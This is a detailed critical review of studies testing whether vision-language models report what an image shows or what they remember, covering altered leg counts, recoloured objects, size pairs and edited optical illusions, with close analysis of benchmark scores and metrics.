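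The human results cover less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a range of about 45% to 96% for the whole benchmark, but the detailed results include only the animals and range from 50% to 94% on counterfactual pictures. Participants didn't have to count the lines on a Go board, and two seconds would hardly be enough time to do so. They also chose from a list of options, which the models didn't have.

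### When the expected number comes from the picture itself

The patterned grids test whether a model needs stored knowledge to make this kind of mistake, because the expected number comes only from the surrounding cells. The models gave that number in 43% of their answers, almost twice as often as the correct number. Their accuracy was lower when a mark was missing (17%) than when the researchers had added one or replaced a dot with another shape (28%). Reasoning didn't seem to help, as the three reasoning models scored between 18% and 21%, while Sonnet-3.7 had the highest accuracy at 34.5%.

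The researchers invented the pattern, so the error doesn't come from a language prior. It doesn't come from a visual prior in the usual sense either, because the model hadn't learned from earlier images what belongs in that cell.

The term "language prior" may not fit every error in the other domains either. The stripes on a flag and the squares on a chessboard also form regular patterns, and a model could miscount them by continuing the pattern, without recalling any fact about the flag or the game. Training a network to predict the next word probably makes it good at continuing patterns in general, but these results don't establish that this causes the errors on the grids.

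Some of the grid errors may come from reading the wrong cell rather than from bias. Cells at the same distance from the edge contain the same number of marks, so a model that reads the wrong cell can easily report exactly the number that the researchers count as biased. The models may also have trouble with the task itself, since about 34% of their answers were neither the right number nor the expected one, compared with 4% for the animals. Vo and colleagues left the grids out of the sanity check because the pattern was new, but they could still have asked about cells that follow it. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the 43% comes from the pattern.

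### What happens when the subject has a name

Printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture lowered average accuracy from 17.05% to 12.56%. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, each lost more than 6 percentage points, about twice as much as GPT-4.1 and Sonnet-3.7.

Putting the name in the question had a similar effect. When Vo and colleagues replaced phrases such as "this puzzle" with "this Sudoku puzzle", accuracy fell by 7.1 points for o4-mini and 2.4 points for Sonnet-3.7. The biggest change was on the chess pieces, where o4-mini lost most of its advantage as its accuracy fell from 44% to 16% and its bias rate rose from 54% to 84%.

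This seems to conflict with Alzahrani and colleagues' finding that removing the subject's name from the question hardly changed accuracy. The results by domain may reconcile the two. For animals, naming the species made no difference to either model's accuracy, which was already at or near zero. The name seems to matter more where the models were still answering a fair number of questions correctly.

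o4-mini also lost 4.8 points on the invented grids, which have no famous name, when the researchers reworded the questions. Some of its decline elsewhere could therefore come from the new wording rather than from stored knowledge.

### Larger models and models trained to count

Vo and colleagues compared two sizes of Mistral's Pixtral and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and in both cases the larger model had the higher bias rate. The rate rose from 59% for the Pixtral with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 72% for the one with 124 billion. For Qwen2.5-VL, it rose from 53% with 7 billion parameters to 68% with 72 billion.

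Accuracy hardly changed between the smaller and larger models, rising by 1.5 points for Pixtral and falling by 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL. But wrong answers other than the usual number fell from 29% to 14% of all answers for Pixtral and from 31% to 18% for Qwen2.5-VL, so more of the larger models' mistakes were the usual number. The researchers conclude that more knowledge leads to more bias. The results fit the idea that the larger models know more about the subjects, but they don't show that the extra knowledge stopped them from counting correctly, because the smaller models couldn't do that either.

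Smaller models also can't always give the usual number. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were nearly perfect on unaltered animals but scored around 65% on other unaltered subjects. Not having learned the usual number could by itself lower their bias rate.

The type of training made a much larger difference than model size. Vo and colleagues tested three open-weight models that can mark objects in an image with coordinates: Moondream-2B, Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B. These three averaged 36.02% on VLMBias, more than twice the score of the five commercial models, with a bias rate of 34.5%. Moondream-2B has only 2 billion parameters, but it got 74% of the animal questions right. Its counting function lists the position of each leg it finds, and the researchers took the length of the list as the answer. The model never has to state a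 number, so it has less opportunity to answer "four" from memory.

The two Molmo models can mark objects before answering, but they did so only about half of the time. The wording of the prompt affected how often they did this: 63% of the time when told to "count" and 39% when asked "how many". Their accuracy was also higher with "count" (45%) than with "how many" (29%), while the commercial models' accuracy barely differed (18% and 16%). On animals, the Molmo models were right 83% and 90% of the time when they marked the legs. The pictures they marked may have been easier, but the result is still striking because Gemini-2.5 Pro scored zero on this task.

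The three models that can mark objects still averaged only 15% on logos and 6% on the patterned grids, where the commercial models did better. Moondream-2B scored 2% on the game boards and 0% on the grids.

*Beyond Perception Errors* also found that training on one kind of counting mainly improves that kind. The two small Qwen2.5-VL models were trained on computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. On the VLMBias animals, where both had started at 0%, training on examples with the right answers raised the 3-billion-parameter model to 34.6% and the larger one to 21.8%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, brought them to 23.1% and 22.2%. Gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent, so a model's overall score can rise without the model getting better at counting unexpected things in general.

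### Do newer models still fail?

Vo and colleagues later added OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4. Grok-4 scored 17.71%, below o4-mini's 20.25%. GPT-5 scored 30.72%, but more than half of its lead over o4-mini came from the chess pieces, where it scored 85%. It scored only 4.8% on the animals.

Most of the later scores come from ByteDance, which uses VLMBias to compare its models with its competitors'. These scores appear in ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), and on its product page, *Seed2.0*.

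| Model | VLMBias score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini-2.5 Pro | 16.0% | Vo and colleagues |
| Google Gemini-2.5 Pro | 24.3% | ByteDance Seed |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% | ByteDance Seed |
| Google Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1% | ByteDance Seed |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | ByteDance Seed |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 30.7% | Vo and colleagues |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | 21.7% | ByteDance Seed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | ByteDance Seed |
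| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 42.8% | ByteDance Seed |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2% | ByteDance Seed |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% | ByteDance Seed |
| ByteDance Seed1.8 | 62.0% | ByteDance Seed |
| ByteDance Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% | ByteDance Seed |
| ByteDance Seed2.0 Lite, April 2026 version | 80.6% | ByteDance Seed |

Models still fail at this, but their error rates now vary widely. GPT-5.4 got more than half of the test wrong, while the best ByteDance model missed about a fifth. Zhang and colleagues measured 75% accuracy for Qwen3.8-27B on 128 questions from the benchmark, which is in the same range as the better scores.

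Small differences in this table mean little. Gemini-2.5 Pro appears twice, with scores 8 points apart, so the two tests must have differed in some way. Averaging the results of Vo and colleagues over all images instead of over the seven domains also raises Gemini-2.5 Pro's score from 16% to about 21%, because the illusions make up the largest set. But such details could not explain the gap between the scores of 16% and 73.5% for two generations of Google's models.

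It is less clear what improved. ByteDance's tables give a single number per model, without results by domain or bias rates, so a reader can't tell whether most of the remaining errors are still the usual count. ByteDance's models also improved suspiciously fast on this test. From Seed1.5-VL to Seed1.8, the score rose from 26.5% to 62.0%, while the score on MMMU, a test of university-level subjects, rose by only 5.5 points. The gain could come from better perception, or from training on pictures like those in VLMBias, which have been public since 2025.

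Two newer tests, both from 2026, use different pictures. Even Sonnet 5 got fewer than half of the answers right on the edited pictures in CounterCount, by Alzahrani and colleagues. CDH-Bench tests for the same failure, but counting is only one of its three kinds of anomaly. Alzahrani and colleagues criticise it for having few counting pairs and some ambiguous images.

ByteDance's tables have no scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4, which all came out later. Seed2.0 Lite does well on VLMBias, but scores differ so much between companies that it would be unwise to assume these models do too.

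## Do models report the colour and size they see or the ones they remember?

When a VLM is asked the colour of a blue strawberry in an image, it usually says blue. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, tested this with Visual CounterFact, a dataset of familiar objects with the wrong colour or relative size. They used three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-Next, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek's Janus-Pro. All three named the altered colour more than 80% of the time. By contrast, the commercial models that Vo and colleagues tested almost never counted an added leg.

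The small models did much worse when asked what colour *most* strawberries are. They often answered blue when shown the blue strawberry.

### How the researchers chose and altered the objects

The colour test needed objects with a well-known colour. Golovanevsky and colleagues started from a psychology dataset in which people had listed the attributes of common things, and kept the 190 objects for which at least 30% of people had mentioned a specific colour. They then used GPT-4o to identify typical colours for the categories in two large image collections, which brought the total to 622. They searched the web for a photograph of each object on a white background and checked the results with GPT-4o, which left 575 objects, 218 of them animals.

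To pick a wrong colour, they asked LLaVA-Next what colour the object is and chose at random from the five common colours the model ranked least likely. They avoided colours close to the real one, such as orange for something red. Software then outlined the object and changed only its hue, so a strawberry, for example, kept its texture and shading.

For the size test, GPT-4o estimated the height and width of each object, and the researchers paired objects whose estimated areas differed by at least a factor of ten. A squirrel is bigger than a cherry, for instance, so the counterfactual image shows a cherry bigger than a squirrel. The bigger object measures 250 by 250 pixels and the smaller one 80 by 80. Both touch the same dashed line, which is meant to keep the smaller object from looking further away.

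The finished dataset has 575 pairs of colour images and 877 pairs of size images, or 2,904 images in total. Later papers report smaller numbers, such as 493 or 469 colour pairs, so their results don't come from exactly the same set of images.

### Two questions about the same picture

Golovanevsky and colleagues asked two questions about each colour image. For the blue strawberry, they asked "What color is this strawberry?" (blue) and "What color are most strawberries?" (red). A model gets the first question wrong if its memory overrides the image, and the second wrong if the reverse happens.

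A model that always reports the visible colour passes the first test and fails the second, and a model that always recalls the usual colour does the opposite. To pass both, a model has to answer the first from the image and the second from memory.

| Model | "This", original image | "This", recoloured image | "Most", original image | "Most", recoloured image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.09% | 81.74% | 84.17% | 37.91% |
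| Qwen2-VL | 85.22% | 83.65% | 87.13% | 47.48% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.78% | 82.61% | 84.52% | 43.30% |

Recolouring the object hardly affected accuracy on the first question; the largest drop was about 4 percentage points, for Janus-Pro. Most of the remaining errors probably have little to do with memory, because the models also gave wrong answers for 13% to 18% of the original images, where the visible colour is the usual one. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that the typical error was a disagreement about shades, such as gold instead of yellow.

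For the second question, recolouring the object cut accuracy roughly in half. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found the same problem in five models. Recolouring lowered accuracy by 40 to 77 points when the question was what colour the object "usually" is, but by at most 7.3 points when the question was about the object in the picture.

| Model | Usual colour, original image | Usual colour, recoloured image |
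|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% |

The high scores on the original images don't prove that the models know the usual colours, because a model can look at the red strawberry and answer red. The sanity check for leg counts had a similar weakness, since a model could pass it from memory. A VLM probably knows what colour strawberries are, but some of the 575 objects are less familiar. Asking the question without a picture would be a better check of what the models know.

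Ortu and colleagues also checked what the models predicted without the image in their sentence-completion test. For the picture of a wolf howling at the sun, Gemma3-12B gave the word "moon" a probability of nearly 100% without the image and 0.02% with it. In LLaVA-NeXT, the probability fell from 78% to 17%. So an image can override a strong association that a model has learned.

This may not always be a failure to retrieve knowledge. VLMs train mostly on questions about the image they are given, so a model might treat "What color are most strawberries?" as a question about the image. It would then give the visible colour even if it could retrieve the usual one. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their result may partly reflect how the models process the two prompts.

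### Other tests of colour

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten open-weight models on 493 of the recoloured objects. They compared the scores each model gave the visible colour and the usual colour as the next word of its answer. The visible colour scored higher in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Errors like the paper's opening example, in which a VLM calls a blue banana yellow, were therefore the less common outcome.

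That measure can be misleading. A model may begin its answer with a word other than the two colours being compared, and then the comparison doesn't tell us much. InternVL2 with 8 billion parameters had the lowest share, 58%, but it was right 83.6% of the time when the researchers scored accuracy on 293 of the images. LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2-VL were right 86.0% and 88.4% of the time, close to the results of Golovanevsky and colleagues.

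Larger models tended to do better on both questions. When the question was about the picture, the larger versions of InternVL2 (87% instead of 58%) and Qwen2-VL (96% instead of 75%) gave the visible colour more often. When it was about the usual colour, the larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and PaliGemma gave the visible colour less often. Larger models are probably better at identifying which of the two colours the question asks for. If they only relied more on memory, they would have given the visible colour less often when asked about the picture too.

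The results were less favourable in a test by Wang and colleagues, who used an image generator to recolour six animals with distinctive colours, such as ravens and flamingos, in natural surroundings. The models had to choose each animal's colour from six options. Qwen3-VL 32B chose correctly for 91.7% of the ordinary animals but only 70.0% of the recoloured ones. It scored 100% on plain coloured shapes, so it had no general difficulty with naming colours. Its accuracy on the recoloured animals rose to 96.7% when the prompt contained worked examples, so it could also recognise their colours.

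So memory does seem to interfere with colour, and more strongly here than in Visual CounterFact. One possible reason is that the list of answers always included the animal's usual colour, whereas the question about the strawberry didn't mention any colours. The background may also matter, since a pink bird standing in a lagoon looks more like a flamingo than a cut-out on white does.

Still, most answers were right. Four other models of similar size averaged 79% to 84% correct on equal numbers of ordinary and recoloured animals. Even if they got every ordinary animal right, they must have got more than half of the recoloured ones right too. All of these tests used open-weight models, so they don't show how the leading commercial models would do.

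### The size results are harder to trust

On the size images, the models again seemed to report what they saw. When asked about the objects in the picture, the three models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested scored between 82% and 94% on the counterfactual images and between 88% and 98% on the originals. When asked what is generally true, LLaVA-Next scored 89.51% on the originals but only 32.16% on the counterfactual images, and Qwen2-VL scored 96.64% and 23.15%.

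But a model could produce nearly the same pattern without comparing sizes. The bigger object covers almost ten times as much of the picture as the smaller one. A model that always names the most prominent object would be right about every image when asked which object is bigger in the picture. When asked which is bigger in general, it would be right about every original image and wrong about every counterfactual one. Qwen2-VL's answers come fairly close to this pattern.

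Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found evidence of such a shortcut. When they changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", the results agreed with those for the original wording only 48% to 54% of the time. A model that compared the two objects should have handled both wordings. The researchers suspect the models were partly reacting to keywords, and they treat their size results with caution.

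The size pictures are also ambiguous in a way that the colour images aren't. A picture of a large cherry next to a small squirrel could be two photographs at different scales, and the dashed line doesn't rule that out, so a person who answers that the squirrel is bigger may still have seen the picture correctly.

### Why is colour so much easier than counting legs?

The gap between colours and legs also appears within a single model, so different models and different pictures can't explain it. Qwen3-VL 32B was right about 70.0% of the recoloured animals but only 4.2% of the animals with altered leg counts. Google's Gemma-4 31B did better on the legs but still got only 21.3% right.

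The most obvious difference is that a new colour covers the whole animal, while an extra leg is a small detail. The results for traffic signs fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues changed the outline of familiar signs, such as by making a stop sign diamond-shaped. Qwen3-VL 32B averaged 87.5% over equal numbers of ordinary and altered signs, so it must have been right about at least 75% of the altered ones. The shape of a stop sign is about as familiar to drivers as the number of legs on a dog is to anyone, but the model was much more accurate on altered signs than on extra legs.

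Counting also takes more steps. A model can name an animal's colour from almost any part of it, but to count the legs it has to find every one, separate those that overlap, and keep track of the total. Qwen3-VL 32B could count up to eight plain circles with 93.8% accuracy, so it was able to count, but circles on a plain background are much easier to separate than legs. The same model was right about only 68% of the *ordinary* animals, so part of its trouble with legs has nothing to do with unexpected numbers. But the drop from 68% to 4.2% is far larger than the drop from 91.7% to 70.0% for colour, so general difficulty with legs can't explain all of it.

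The third possibility is that models learn a stronger association between animals and their usual number of legs than between objects and their usual colours. Dogs almost always have four legs, while colours vary with lighting, ripeness and paint. Captions also often mention colour, as in "a blue car", so training provides many examples that link colour words to the colours in images. Captions rarely mention that a dog has four legs.

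A strong expectation isn't enough to make a model ignore the image, though. Gemma3-12B was almost certain about the moon before it saw the sun in the image, but then it changed its answer. This is only one example, but it suggests that a large and obvious change can override even a very strong prior. The size of the change and the difficulty of counting therefore seem to matter more than the strength of the expectation.

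The existing tests don't show which of those two matters more, because the small changes nearly always require counting. A picture of a familiar flag with one thin stripe in the wrong colour would help. If models named that stripe's colour correctly, the size of the change would be a less convincing explanation for the leg results.

### What knowledge does to colour in people

People's knowledge of an object can also affect the colour they see, which psychologists call the memory colour effect. Researchers measure it by asking people to adjust a picture's colour until it looks grey. *An Easy Way to Show Memory Color Effects* (Witzel, 2016) explains that people see a fruit as tinted with its typical colour even when the picture is the same neutral grey as the background. *A Bayesian Model of the Memory Colour Effect* describes a similar experiment with man-made objects, in which 25 German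 observers adjusted pictures of objects such as a yellow mailbox and a red fire extinguisher. Recently learned colours may not be enough to cause the effect. In *Newly learned shape–color associations show signatures of reliability-weighted averaging without forced fusion*, people learned new pairings of shapes and colours, and the average shift went slightly in the opposite direction for all five colours tested. Making a grey banana look yellowish takes a much weaker influence than making a blue one look yellow. VLMs might have a slight bias of this kind too, but a test that only asks for the name of a colour wouldn't detect it.

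## Do models see an altered illusion or recall the textbook answer?

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs are the same size, but the one ringed by large circles looks smaller to most people than the one ringed by small circles. The rings are the inducers, the part of an illusion that misleads people. The textbook answer is "equal", and as with a photograph of an ordinary dog, a correct answer doesn't show whether a VLM used the image or recalled the answer. Researchers therefore also draw an altered version that keeps the rings but makes the discs different sizes, so that "equal" is wrong.

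### Why an average near 50% can be misleading

OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 71.49% on IllusionVQA, an older benchmark without altered figures, and Vo and colleagues suspected that models had memorised the answers. For VLMBias, they drew 66 original and 66 altered figures of six illusions: Ebbinghaus, Müller-Lyer, Ponzo, Poggendorff, Zöllner and vertical-horizontal. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. They asked the same yes/no question about both versions of each illusion. All five models could name every illusion and state the usual question and its answer.

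The models scored only 23.74% on the altered figures alone, well below their overall average of 50.87%, which on its own would look like guessing. Overall scores ranged from 48.61% for GPT-4.1 to 54.29% for Sonnet-3.7.

Two rates help to explain this. The hit rate *H* is the share of altered figures that a model calls different, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of original figures that it calls different. ("Different" here also stands for "not parallel" or "not aligned", depending on the illusion.) With equal numbers of both versions,

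$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H - F}{2}.$$

An average of 50% therefore means that *H* equals *F*, so the model answers "different" at the same rate whether that answer is true or false. The average doesn't show what that rate is. A model that always answers "equal" (*H* = *F* = 0), one that always answers "different" and one that flips a coin all average 50%.

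In VLMBias, *H* was 23.74%, and the overall average implies that *F* was about 22%. The models gave the textbook answer to 78% of the original figures and 76% of the altered ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two versions at all. (Vo and colleagues put the share of wrong textbook answers at 78.02%. That can't be right for the altered figures, since only 76.26% of those answers were wrong, but it matches the originals.)

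A model that can't see small differences in size would also call the discs equal in both versions, so these results don't show that the models recalled anything. A test needs to include the same discs without the rings to separate the two explanations.

### How VI-Probe works

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VI-Probe, a test that includes such controls. It covers 27 illusions, some of which are variants of the same figure. Of these, 11 concern size or length, 7 concern colour or brightness, and 9 concern orientation, such as whether lines are parallel. A program draws each original figure and ten versions altered by different amounts. For each of these images, it also draws a matched control without the inducers and a version with visual hints, such as a measuring grid. The published dataset, *VI Probe* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 9,570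 images, including 290 original illusions and 2,900 altered ones.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, asking two opposite questions about each image. For the Ebbinghaus figure, one question is whether the discs are the same size, and the reversed one is whether they are different. A model that understands both questions should say yes to one and no to the other. The four measures are shares of all images:

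- **Polarity-Flip Consistency (PFC):** the two answers are opposites, whether or not they are right.
- **Polarity-Flip Accuracy (PFA):** both answers are right.
- **Coherent but Wrong (CbW):** the answers are opposites but both are wrong, so CbW = PFC − PFA.
- **Template Fixation Index (TFI):** the model gives the same answer to both questions, so TFI = 1 − PFC.

Across originals, altered figures, controls and altered figures with hints, GPT-5 answered consistently on 92.32% of images (PFC) and both consistently and correctly on 61.24% (PFA). It was therefore consistently wrong on 31.08%. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-VL-3B contradicted itself on 46.82% of images (TFI), so we can infer little from its accuracy about what it sees.

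All VI-Probe accuracies below are PFAs. Flipping a coin for each question in a pair gets both right only 25% of the time, so models that average 48% on the illusions aren't guessing that way. A model that consistently says "same" averages 50%.

GPT-5 comes close to always giving the textbook answer. It scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones, for an average of 48.09%. GPT-5-Nano had almost the same average, 46.81%, but scored 46.21% on the originals and 47.41% on the altered ones.

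### Memory or poor eyesight?

To judge how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the illusion itself, Sun and colleagues compare it with the drop on the controls. Let *A* be accuracy on the illusions and *C* accuracy on the controls, both as fractions. Then

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{altered}}|}{|C_{\text{original}} - C_{\text{altered}}| + 0.001},$$

where the small constant prevents division by zero. For GPT-5, this gives

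$$R = \frac{91.72 - 4.45}{96.55 - 52.24} = \frac{87.27}{44.31} = 1.97.$$

The researchers interpret an *R* well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides the image, a value near 1 as competition between memory and perception, and a value below 1 as a sign that the model's vision is the bottleneck.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
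| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.69% | 23.14% | 88.97% | 30.34% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.17% | 17.83% | 91.72% | 23.83% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

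Scores also fell sharply on the controls, which have no inducers and so no famous illusion to recognise. When the right answer changed, 14 of the 15 models lost between 22 and 69 points. GPT-5 lost 44 points, about half of its drop on the illusions. That part of the drop can be explained without any memory of the illusion. The model may have missed small differences, or it may say "same" whenever it isn't sure. The question's wording could also contribute, because "Are the two circles the same size?" sounds like a question about an illusion even when the image shows two plain circles.

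Adding the inducers lowered GPT-5's accuracy on altered figures from 52% to 4%, while its accuracy on the originals stayed above 90%. We would expect this from a model that recognises the figure and recalls "equal". For Qwen3-VL-235B, the inducers lowered accuracy on altered figures by only 7 points, but the model had already missed most of the differences without them. These results give some support to the claim that different models fail for different reasons.

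Opus 4.1's results fit the theory less well. The inducers lowered its accuracy by 22 points on altered figures, but also by 21 points on the originals, where recalling the textbook answer should have helped. The extra lines and circles may have made the comparison harder, or the illusion may have misled the model as it misleads people.

*R* is a poor guide to why a model answers as it does. Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both have a low *R*, but Sun and colleagues describe Haiku as relying on what it sees and Qwen as having weak vision. *R* also doesn't show whether a model's score rose or fell between the original and altered figures. In an additional test on size illusions, Sun and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o-mini scored 19.83% on the originals and 66.94% on the altered figures. Its *R* was 1.15, on the "memory" side of the scale, although it rarely gave the correct textbook answer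 on the originals.

### The pattern changes from one illusion to the next

Each model's errors are hard to attribute to a single cause when the Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer results are considered separately. The five models below were right about every original figure and every equal control, so the table shows only their accuracy when the discs differed in size or the lines differed in length.

| Model | Ebbinghaus, with rings | Ebbinghaus, without rings | Müller-Lyer, with arrowheads | Müller-Lyer, without arrowheads |
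|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 83% | 1% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0% | 80% | 3% | 88% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 71% | 1% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0% | 45% | 99% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6% | 62% | 25% | 20% |

On the Ebbinghaus figure, all five models show the pattern that Sun and colleagues associate with memory, including the two Qwen models, which are supposedly limited by their vision. The models noticed many of the size differences between bare discs but almost none once the rings were added. On the Müller-Lyer figure, *R* is about 8 for Opus 4.1 and 2.2 for GPT-5, so by the researchers' measure Opus depends more on memory than GPT-5 does.

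Qwen3-VL-235B did far better with the arrowheads than without them. The researchers suggest that the model uses the geometry of the figure. The arrowheads mark the ends of the lines, which could make their lengths easier to compare. Each illusion has only 11 original figures, all drawn by the same program, so quirks in the drawings could affect these results.

Sun and colleagues also removed the lines and discs, leaving only the inducers. Shown only arrowheads, GPT-5 still answered that the two black lines were equal. The researchers call this pure hallucination and cite Tomer Ullman's finding that VLMs report illusions where none exist. But the question is worded as if the lines were there, and the format allows only yes or no. The model could also be comparing the gaps between the arrowheads. The results for the Ebbinghaus rings don't fully fit the memory explanation either. Opus 4.1 never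 gave the textbook answer when the discs were missing, but always gave it when they were present and differed in size.

### What the strength scale measures

Varying how much the discs differ should also help reveal recall. A model that compares the discs should become more accurate as the difference grows, while the accuracy of one that always recalls "equal" should stay near zero.

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5's accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength of change, which they interpret as complete memory override. But they also report its accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the strength rose. Two bare circles should become easier to tell apart as the difference in their sizes grows, so this result makes no sense if a higher strength means a bigger change.

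The paper's appendix defines the scale only as "perturbation strength". In the *VI Probe* files, the altered Müller-Lyer figures have strengths of 0.5 to 0.9 and 1.1 to 1.5, but not 1.0, and the right answer to whether the lines are equal is "No". The number is most likely a multiplier for the length of one line, with 1.0 making the lines equal. If so, the lines differ most at 0.5 and 1.5 and least at 0.9 and 1.1. Accuracy would then be expected to fall as the number rises from 0.5 towards 1.0, because the lines become more alike.

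This doesn't fully explain the published curves. The paper also refers to strengths of ±0.5 and ±1.0, which don't match the file names, and other illusions may use the scale differently. Its accuracy figures also conflict. It gives OpenAI's flagship models an accuracy of 45% to 55% on altered illusions at ±0.5, but GPT-5 averaged 4.45% over all ten strengths, so it can't have reached 45% at any of them.

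The comparison with people depends on the same scale. The researchers marked the strength at which people noticed about 95% of the changes, and they report that most models failed before reaching it. If a higher strength means a bigger change, the models failed on differences that people sometimes miss too. Otherwise, it is unclear what failing "before" that point means. The averages over all strengths don't depend on what a higher strength means, so the gap between GPT-5's 4% with inducers and 52% without them is better evidence than the curves.

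### Does an instruction to ignore prior knowledge restore sight?

Sun and colleagues also repeated the test on the size illusions, this time instructing the models to judge only by what is visible in the image, set aside world knowledge, and weigh "equal" and "not equal" against the visual evidence. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 63.97 points on the altered figures but fell by 84.30 points on the originals.

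| Model | Original, without → with instruction | Altered, without → with instruction | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35% → 14.05% | 1.98% → 65.95% | 50.2% → 40.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 89.26% → 60.33% | 6.78% → 41.40% | 48.0% → 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.90% → 53.72% | 30.41% → 51.57% | 51.2% → 52.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.69% → 58.68% | 22.98% → 51.24% | 50.3% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.21% → 65.29% | 2.23% → 22.89% | 48.2% → 44.1% |
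| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.57% → 38.02% | 17.36% → 30.66% | 14.5% → 34.3% |

The researchers conclude that GPT-5 can see the differences once the instruction keeps it from relying on memory. The score on altered figures can't establish this, because a model that always answered "different" would score 100%.

Hit and false-alarm rates are more useful here. With the instruction, GPT-5 correctly called 65.95% of the altered figures different in both of its answers, but it was right about only 14.05% of the originals. On the other 85.95%, it either called equal shapes different in both answers or contradicted itself, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 86%. That rate would be lower than the hit rate only if GPT-5 had contradicted itself on more than 20% of the originals. In the main tests, it did so on 8% to 17% of images, depending on which types of image the researchers included. So with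 the instruction, GPT-5 probably said "different" at least as often when the shapes were equal as when they weren't, which is not what we would expect if the instruction had helped it see the difference.

The instruction made GPT-5 switch from "same" to "different" only when the inducers were present. On equal shapes without inducers it was still right 100% of the time, and on unequal ones its accuracy rose slightly, from 59.92% to 65.37%. GPT-5 may have recognised the illusion and, told to set aside what it knew, given the opposite of the textbook answer. It may also have taken "direct visual perception" to mean how the figure looks to people, in which case "different" is a reasonable answer about two equal discs that look unequal.

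A better test would ask which disc is larger, using only altered figures and making the left disc larger in half of them. A model that had merely switched to saying "different" would have to guess which disc was larger and would be correct about half the time.

For most of the other models in the table, accuracy on the originals fell by roughly as much as accuracy on the altered figures rose. Average accuracy across the two versions barely changed for Opus 4.1 and GPT-5-Mini, so the instruction mainly changed how readily these models answer "different". Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved on both versions, possibly because its answers contradicted each other less often, but it remained below the 50% that a model would get by consistently giving one answer.

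On the controls, which show bare shapes, the instruction raised the share of differences that Qwen3-VL-32B recognised from 15.62% to 55.70%. The model was still right about every equal pair, so it could evidently see many differences that it hadn't reported without the instruction. GPT-5-Mini improved from 32.64% to 58.10% and lost only 3 points on the equal pairs. A model calling an altered control "same" is therefore weak evidence of limited vision, and so is a low *R*, which depends on those controls. In counting tests, by contrast, telling models to rely on the image barely helped.

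Visual hints (marks and grids) raised the 15 models' accuracy on the original size illusions by 6.1 points on average but lowered it on the altered ones by 5.4 points. Sun and colleagues think the hints strengthened the association with the textbook figure. But a general shift towards answering "same" would also produce this pattern, and the results with hints don't include the controls needed to distinguish the two explanations.

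### A newer model with edited figures

A competition at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, set a similar task with 630 original and altered illusions. It scored the two versions separately and averaged the results, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score 50%. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-place entry, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

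Without help, Opus 4.6 scored 62.75% on a sample that supposedly had 63 images. That score and those of the other simple methods all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 51, so the comparison may have left some images out. The sample also seems easier than the full test, because an early version of the team's system scored 77.77% on the sample but only 56.67% on the full test. Opus 4.6 would therefore probably not do much better than 50% on the full test without help.

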